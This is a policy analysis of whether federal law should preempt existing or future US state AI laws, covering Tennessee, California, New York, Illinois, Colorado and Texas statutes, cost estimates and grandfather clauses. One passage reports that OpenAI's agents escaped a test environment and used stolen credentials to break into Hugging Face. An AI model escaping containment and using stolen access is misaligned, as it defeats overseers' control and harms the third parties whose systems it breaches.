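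### Tennessee and the burden condition

Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, added a person's voice to the state's existing protections for name, image and likeness. It covers imitations as well as actual recordings, which matters to Nashville's music business because federal copyright in a recording does not stop anyone from making a new recording that sounds like it. The act lets record companies sue on behalf of artists under exclusive contract. It also applies to people who distribute software whose primary purpose is to copy a particular person's voice or likeness without permission.

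Haykel thought the original moratorium might void Tennessee's act, depending on whether a court examined the 2024 amendment alone or the whole statute. The amendment alone looks like a response to AI, but the statute protects people against unauthorised copying in general. Tennessee could have argued that the amendment only closed a loophole. Illinois would have had a harder time defending its digital replica law, which Cantwell describes as allowing lawsuits against people who use generative AI to make unauthorised replicas.

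The Blackburn–Cruz compromise would have exempted laws on likeness and child safety, but only if they placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Because of the word "or", a state would have had to show that the burden was neither undue nor disproportionate, and the second test is ambiguous. A law about a harm that mainly AI causes would usually fail if a court compared the burden on AI with the burden on other technologies, but many such laws would pass if it compared the burden with the seriousness of the harm. The ELVIS Act's ban on selling a singer's imitated voice might survive either comparison, since it applies equally to a human impersonator, but the act's provision on software is more at risk.

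Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, also objected that the burden condition left the compromise broad enough to threaten most efforts to make technology safer. New York's 2025 rules for AI companions, for example, require companies to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind users every three hours that they are not talking to a human. Because these duties apply only to AI companies, a company could argue that the burden is disproportionate by definition. On this reading, the exemption would easily have covered a general law against child sexual abuse material, which the moratorium already spared, but not laws written for chatbots.

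That reading may be too pessimistic. Courts try not to interpret a clause so that it does nothing, and a judge would probably have found that the exemption saved at least some laws aimed at AI. But states would have had to go to court to learn which ones, and any company a state sued over harm to a child could have raised the burden condition in its defence.

### California, New York and Illinois

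Three California laws were at risk. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. Frontier developers must also publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. AB 2013, also in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data, including its sources, its copyright status and any use of synthetic data. SB 942 requires large providers to put visible and hidden labels in AI-generated images, video and audio, and to offer a free tool for detecting them. California later delayed the start of SB 942 from January to August 2026.

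In Haykel's view, the 2025 moratorium would probably have stopped California from enforcing AB 2013 and SB 942. SB 53 was still a bill when the House voted, but the moratorium's ten-year bar on enforcement would have covered it once it became law. Because AB 2013 compels disclosure, it also fits one of the categories that officials were directed to look for under the December 2025 executive order.

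Governor Gavin Newsom defended SB 53 as a balance between protecting the public and letting the AI industry grow. His defence carries some weight because in 2024 he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and much stricter bill that would have required safety assessments, independent audits and a way to shut a model down. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, presented SB 53 as support for innovation with sensible limits. Attorney General Rob Bonta was one of 40 attorneys general who opposed the 2025 moratorium.

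Bullock also considers SB 53 a light burden, and gives xAI as an example. The company complies by publishing a framework that describes its safety practices only in general terms, and California has no realistic way to demand more. Cancelling SB 53 would therefore save developers little. Developers have more reason to worry about what California does next. In September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend new safety plans, which Mills expects to include external evaluators and wider incident reporting. Newsom also signed SB 813, under which California will certify independent organisations to verify companies' safety claims. A ban on new state laws would address that worry and leave SB 53 in force.

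New York's RAISE Act imposes transparency and reporting duties much like those in California's SB 53. It also creates an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services and takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *The AI Enforcement Seesaw*. A federal law passed in 2026 that exempted only state laws already "in effect" would have protected SB 53 but not the RAISE Act. The Department of Financial Services can write some rules, but Bullock doubts that a state financial regulator could police Californian software companies as closely as the federal Commerce Department could.

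The RAISE Act also brought AI money into a congressional race. Alex Bores, who sponsored the act in the state Assembly, ran for a Manhattan seat in 2026. He was the first target of Leading the Future, a super PAC whose backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. A super PAC is a political committee that can spend unlimited sums independently of candidates.

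Illinois went further than the other two states by requiring outside audits of frontier developers. But each developer pays its own auditor, and the statute doesn't explicitly empower any state agency to write detailed rules. Bullock expects auditors to compete for business by being lenient. The drafters of the three states' frontier laws meant them as a foundation, and he thinks losing the stronger laws that states might pass between 2027 and 2029 would be worse than losing the existing ones.

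### Two lists for the Great American AI Act

The Great American AI Act, a June 2026 discussion draft, would have suspended for three years any state law "specifically regulating" the development of an AI model. In a document that Roll Call described, Trahan's office listed the laws it expected the draft to affect. Bullock produced a longer list.

| State law | Trahan's office | Bullock |
|---|---|---|
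| Frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois | Affected ("federalized") | Affected |
| California AB 2013, training data | Affected | Affected |
| California SB 942, content labels | Watermarking part affected | Not discussed |
| Texas TRAIGA | Not named | Affected |
| Colorado SB 189 | Not named | Affected |
| Some California privacy rules on automated decisions | Not named | Affected |
| Child-safety chatbot laws, such as Idaho's | Not named | Uncertain |

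Trahan's office used "federalized" to mean that federal standards would replace the state ones and that state attorneys general could still enforce the federal standards. The draft did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it, Roll Call reported, so the state statutes would have lost their effect either way.

Trahan's shorter list goes beyond the three frontier laws to include AB 2013, which requires a developer to disclose what data it used but does not restrict its choice of data. If that counts as regulating development, many other disclosure duties might too. The list is hard to reconcile with some commentators' view that the draft would reach only the frontier laws.

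The draft defined development as what a developer does to a model before deployment, including setting training objectives, training or fine-tuning it, and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. Part of Texas's TRAIGA, in force since January 2026, fits that definition well. As Bullock notes, it bars people from building AI systems in order to generate child sexual abuse material or unlawful deepfakes. His claim that the draft would "almost certainly" preempt Colorado's SB 189 is weaker. The draft might preempt the developer's documentation duties, but the required notices, corrections and human reviews concern a company's use of a finished product, and the draft exempted post-deployment activities. The same objection applies to California's automated-decision rules, which take effect on January 1, 2027. As Zweifel-Keegan describes them, they mainly require businesses to notify people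 and offer them an opt-out or a human appeal.

Chatbot laws are harder to classify because the same duty can fall before or after deployment, depending on how a company meets it. Suppose a state bans chatbots from having sexual conversations with children. The law applies to the company that runs the chatbot, so it looks like a rule on deployment. If the company can comply by checking ages or filtering replies, the exemption for post-deployment activities should protect the law from preemption. But if filters let too much through and only retraining works, the law in practice regulates how the developer trains its model. Bullock expects courts to consider that practical effect, and he leaves open whether laws like Idaho's would be preempted.

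A judge would therefore have to decide whether filters work well enough, and the answer could change as they improve. It could also differ between companies. A small business that rents another firm's model usually cannot retrain it, so for that business the law regulates filters or the choice of supplier. Retraining is ambiguous too, because a state could argue that changing a chatbot already on the market happens after deployment, and the company could reply that the retrained version is a new model it has not yet deployed. New York's three-hour reminder raises none of these problems, because a company can add it to the app without changing the model.

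## The arguments for cancelling existing laws and for sparing them

Almost nobody argues for blocking new state AI laws while leaving every existing one in force. Companies that want preemption usually want it to cover both existing and new laws, and most of their opponents want states to keep their existing laws and the power to pass more. Alliance for the Future's *Why We Need Federal Preemption on AI* came closest to supporting a block on new laws only, welcoming the House moratorium of May 2025 as a "national pause on new state-level laws". But the moratorium also barred states from enforcing existing AI laws, so the group was supporting their suspension too.

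### The patchwork

If Congress spared enacted laws, a company operating nationwide would still have to satisfy every state's AI rules at once. More than 40 trade associations and free-market groups, including CCIA, NetChoice and the R Street Institute, asked Congress for temporary preemption in Americans for Prosperity's letter *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026). Like the sponsors of the 2025 moratorium, they argued that differing rules raise costs and hurt small companies most. They also objected that a few states could end up setting national standards. They didn't specify which "certain" AI laws Congress should preempt, or whether these include laws already in force.

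Crenshaw and Richards (2025) wrote for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that the most restrictive state in effect sets the rules for national businesses, and named Colorado and California as examples.

The two complaints partly conflict. If companies follow the strictest state's rules everywhere, they have one set of rules, though most Americans cannot vote out the legislators who wrote them. If companies adapt their products to each state, they may need 50 versions. Americans for Tax Reform called it impossible for companies using AI to comply with 50 state laws, and CCIA warns of conflicting duties, but neither names two enacted laws that a company cannot obey at the same time.

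State AI rules vary more on some subjects than on others. Bullock describes the transparency requirements of California, New York and Illinois for frontier developers as substantially identical. The startup group Engine sees more variation among rules on particular products and uses, the kind of rules legislators favoured in 2026. According to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), the main problem for startups is inconsistency between the rules rather than any single rule. Inconsistency is therefore a weak reason to cancel the frontier laws, which the FRONTIER Act would probably displace, and a stronger reason to cancel rules on chatbots and automated decisions, most of which that bill would leave in place.

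OpenAI has changed its position as states have passed laws. In March 2025, when more than 781 bills were pending, it asked the federal government to preempt state AI laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* (2025). The National Law Review noted that OpenAI's submission acknowledged this would "require an act of Congress". By July 2026, California, New York and Illinois had all passed frontier safety measures. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, praised them on OpenAI's behalf as "reverse federalism", in which states copy one another's laws until these amount to a national standard. He still warned about a patchwork, but his concern was that states would add to the core the three laws share.

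Other companies' views on enacted laws are harder to establish. Google also asked for preemption in 2025, according to TechTarget's *Google, OpenAI target state laws in AI action plan*. Meta's position can only be inferred from that of its trade association, CCIA, which also lobbies for Amazon, Apple and Google, according to CFO Dive. Andreessen Horowitz helps fund the super PAC that opposed the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, which suggests the firm dislikes that law but doesn't show what it thinks of a grandfather clause.

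### What compliance costs

Most of the published estimates do not measure the cost of the laws now in force. The largest comes from CCIA's Trevor Wagener, who calculated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) sets out his method:

- **Cheaper contracts, $39 billion.** Wagener assumes that uniform rules would raise AI use among professional-services contractors by a fifth. Workers who use AI are 15 percent more productive on CCIA's figures, so productivity would rise by 3 percent. He applies that saving to $1.3 trillion of federal contracts over ten years.
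- **Extra tax revenue, $561 billion.** Wagener takes a Penn Wharton forecast that AI will raise GDP by 1.5 percent by 2035 and assumes that the government collects 17.3 percent of the additional output.

The second step assumes that, without preemption, state laws would prevent all the growth that Penn Wharton expected from AI. If preemption accounted for a tenth of that growth, the extra revenue would be about $56 billion. In another version of the calculation, Wagener got a total of at most $269 billion.

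CCIA also counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, using data updated on July 10. Texas had passed twelve, North Dakota and Utah ten each, and California three, not yet including SB 53. The number of laws is a poor measure of the burden, since companies complain most about California, which had passed far fewer than several Republican states.

The Chamber's estimate starts from Colorado's 2024 AI Act. The Common Sense Institute had projected that Colorado would lose 40,000 jobs and $7 billion in output by 2030 because of the act. Crenshaw and Richards applied the Institute's method to the whole country and found that it could lose up to 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion in GDP if productivity fell by 1 percent. But Colorado replaced the act before it took effect, and no other state had adopted it. The figures therefore describe what might happen if every state copied Colorado's original act.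 They support blocking new laws but provide almost no evidence about the benefit of cancelling current ones.

The Chamber also surveyed small businesses. About 65 percent worried that conflicting state and local AI laws would raise their litigation and compliance costs, and a third said they would use AI less if they had to comply with rules like Colorado's and California's. Crenshaw and Richards do not give the sample size or the wording of the questions, and their results do not separate existing laws from new ones. The App Association (2025) cites a finding that compliance makes up 17 percent of the cost of building a regulated AI system, but that figure comes from an EU-funded study and does not measure the cost of American state laws.

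California's rules on automated decisions offer better evidence, because officials had to estimate their cost. *How much might AI legislation cost in the U.S* quotes an official analysis that put it at about $835 million in the first year and $125 million to $250 million a year afterwards. Crenshaw and Richards give a lower total of just over half a billion dollars. Engine's *How 2025 state legislative sessions grew the AI patchwork* reports that the state's estimate for a single startup was tens of thousands of dollars at the outset and more each year, and that some economists thought this too low. The same package also included cybersecurity audits with a first-year cost of $2 billion, and AI preemption would probably leave most of that cost in place.

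In November 2025, *AI Federalism* (Bullock, 2025) said that the state AI laws then in effect placed no significant burden on companies that develop or use AI. That remained largely true in 2026. Of the laws that took effect that year, California's SB 53 and AB 2013 mainly require paperwork, and Texas's TRAIGA bars developers from building AI for purposes that few legitimate companies have. California's labelling law, SB 942, is more demanding because large providers have to build new tools.

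The claim may not hold for much longer, because California's automated-decision rules and New York's RAISE Act take effect in January 2027, and Colorado's SB 189 could follow if the court lifts its pause. Cancelling existing laws in 2027 would relieve companies of more requirements than cancelling them a year earlier.

### Protections already in force

Opponents of cancellation answer that people already rely on these laws. In May 2025, 40 state attorneys general objected that the House moratorium "purports to wipe away any state-level frameworks already in place" without replacing them. *Ten Years of Total Immunity*, an unsigned Senate Commerce Committee memo against the moratorium, quotes their letter.

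In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a library of open-source AI. By September, 26 attorneys general from both parties had cited that attack in calling for federal oversight of safety testing that would also preserve the states' ability to oversee the industry, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans with Comprehensive Framework* (2026).

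State legislators were just as bipartisan. On June 16, 2026, 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent asked Congress to drop preemption from the Great American AI Act, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan*. In their letter, quoted in Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption*, the legislators said the draft would override state laws on AI development "without implementing a federal framework to replace current state protections". The draft contained detailed federal rules on frontier safety, so the criticism is wrong there, but it is fairer on child safety, where Bullock found no provisions.

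Alejandra Montoya-Boyer of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights raised a similar objection about civil rights, warning that faulty AI could shut people out of jobs, housing and health care. Trahan replied that states would keep their authority over how companies use and deploy AI, including over discrimination, deception and harm to consumers.

Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said the draft "trades away existing and future child safety, civil rights and consumer protection laws", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). The leaders of a teachers' union and a flight attendants' union rejected the draft because it "blocks responsible state laws", without distinguishing existing laws from new ones.

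The governors' views on existing laws mostly have to be inferred from how they treated their own states' laws. Ned Lamont of Connecticut signed SB 5, a broad AI law, in 2026 even though CCIA had asked him to veto it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Kathy Hochul of New York celebrated a law on AI in advertising taking effect that June. But Jared Polis of Colorado supported the 2025 moratorium, although it would have suspended an act he had signed.

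Supporters of preemption reply that general laws would still protect people. The coalition led by Americans for Prosperity says existing laws would continue to apply, and the Chamber wants states to go on enforcing their consumer protection, privacy and discrimination statutes. Two lawsuits in the Senate memo support this argument, because the plaintiffs did not have to wait for a new AI statute to sue. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024 over her son's suicide, before New York had adopted its rules on AI companions. The families of two patients sued UnitedHealth in 2023, alleging that it used AI to wrongly deny care.

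The memo argues that the 2025 exemption for general laws would not have saved any state laws. AI often replaces a person, so there may be no comparable non-AI system to which a state could apply the same requirement. That was a weakness in the drafting, but the memo goes too far when it concludes that a self-driving car could have ignored the speed limit in a school zone. A court would probably not have treated a speed limit as a regulation of AI.

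A more basic limitation of general laws is that they mostly apply after someone has been hurt, and a victim has to know enough to sue. A job applicant rejected by a program may never learn that a program was involved. Illinois's law on video interviews and Colorado's SB 189 require companies to tell people, so cancelling them would also make it harder to use the discrimination statutes that supporters of preemption promise to keep.

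### Replacing state laws with federal ones

A middle position is to cancel only the state laws that a federal rule replaces. In *AI Federalism*, Bullock argues that the scope of preemption should match that of the federal policy that comes with it. For example, a federal statute that protected whistleblowers at AI companies and required transparency from frontier developers could override the corresponding parts of SB 53 and leave other state laws alone.

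Bullock bases this on how Congress has treated earlier technologies. Even after the Airline Deregulation Act, states could still regulate matters such as airport zoning and liability for damaged luggage. Cities were the first to regulate electricity, states began to take over in 1907, and Congress gave a federal agency authority over interstate wholesale sales in 1935. He argues that nobody could have divided these responsibilities sensibly a few years after the technology appeared. Congress overrode state laws once it knew what it wanted to regulate and had seen which state rules caused problems.

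This approach makes existing laws better candidates for cancellation than future ones, because Congress can examine the effects of laws already in force. Prospective-only preemption instead spares the laws that Congress can assess and blocks others before anyone has written them.

Bullock accepts that his approach is slow and may let some harmful state laws take effect. He also accepts that early regulation can be hard to undo and that a polarised Congress may struggle to override state laws one subject at a time.

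OpenAI now supports a version of this exchange. Its June 2026 blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, proposes a national framework based on the states' frontier safety laws. The blogger thezvi writes in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* that the federal version would include audits, incident reports and whistleblower protections, and that Congress would preempt state frontier safety laws in return. Lehane would leave other subjects, such as protecting young people, to the states. Anthropic opposed the 2025 moratorium and proposed federal transparency rules for frontier developers, which fits the same approach. But its opposition to the moratorium does not show that it wants to keep every existing state law.

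OpenAI has offered less in the past. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that in March 2025 Lehane suggested exempting companies from state rules on frontier security if they voluntarily let a federal institute review their models. That August, OpenAI (2025) asked California to treat developers as compliant if they had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined a parallel framework such as the EU's code of practice. The August proposal would have kept the state law but made it largely redundant for those companies. It also shows that a state can defer to another regulator's rules without federal preemption.

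Deciding what counts as a replacement is harder. Bullock praises a plan by the policy writer Dean Ball as a good starting point for discussion. The plan would require transparency from AI developers under federal law and, for three years, preempt state laws on algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure and mental health. But a transparency rule replaces only the disclosure laws. A state would lose its algorithmic discrimination law, for example, without gaining a federal rule on that subject. The plan is therefore more a political trade than the close match between state laws and their federal replacements that Bullock recommends elsewhere in the same essay.

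Industry groups may also reject the federal rules offered in exchange for preemption. NetChoice signed the January 2026 letter in favour of preemption, but in June it criticised the Great American AI Act's "aggressive auditing regime" as a threat to trade secrets. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action welcomed the audits but still wanted states to lead on AI protections.

Congress could close the gap that Americans for Responsible Innovation criticised in the FRONTIER Act by keeping each state duty enforceable until the matching federal duty takes effect. Trahan's proposed federal floor would protect stricter state laws permanently, but it would not satisfy companies whose main complaint is that laws differ from state to state.

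### Existing laws and future ones

Bullock thinks the states' future laws matter more than their existing ones because he expects models to become more capable and their risks harder to deny, letting states pass laws that were politically unrealistic in 2026. If he is right, a grandfather clause is a weak concession to AI safety groups. It would preserve SB 53, whose demands are modest, and prevent California from passing anything stronger.

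Recent legislation on frontier safety supports him. SB 53 had been in force for only a few months when Illinois legislators passed a bill that added mandatory outside audits. The evidence is weaker on other subjects. Colorado dropped its duty of care before it applied to anyone, and Engine reports that broad AI frameworks lost ground across the states in 2026. On those subjects, legislators may go on passing narrow laws instead of stronger ones.

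Consumer and civil-rights groups have more to gain from a grandfather clause, because rules on companion chatbots and hiring software protect people now. But the benefit would vary by state. By CCIA's count, Massachusetts legislators introduced 54 AI bills in 2025 and had enacted none by July, and nine other states had also enacted none. A ban on new laws would stop those states from copying protections that people elsewhere could keep.

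Bullock's reasoning also implies that a grandfather clause would do the industry little harm. Companies would have to comply with today's modest duties but would be protected from stricter ones later. Yet the main trade associations have not proposed this compromise. They may find the existing laws more burdensome than he does, or they may hope to avoid both the existing duties and the future ones.

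A ban on new laws could also prevent states from easing their old ones. If Congress had blocked new AI laws in 2025 and spared those already enacted, Colorado's 2024 act would have survived, but its lighter replacement, SB 189, might have counted as new. Without an exception for amendments that reduce a company's duties, Colorado might have had to either keep an act that its governor disliked or repeal it without a replacement.
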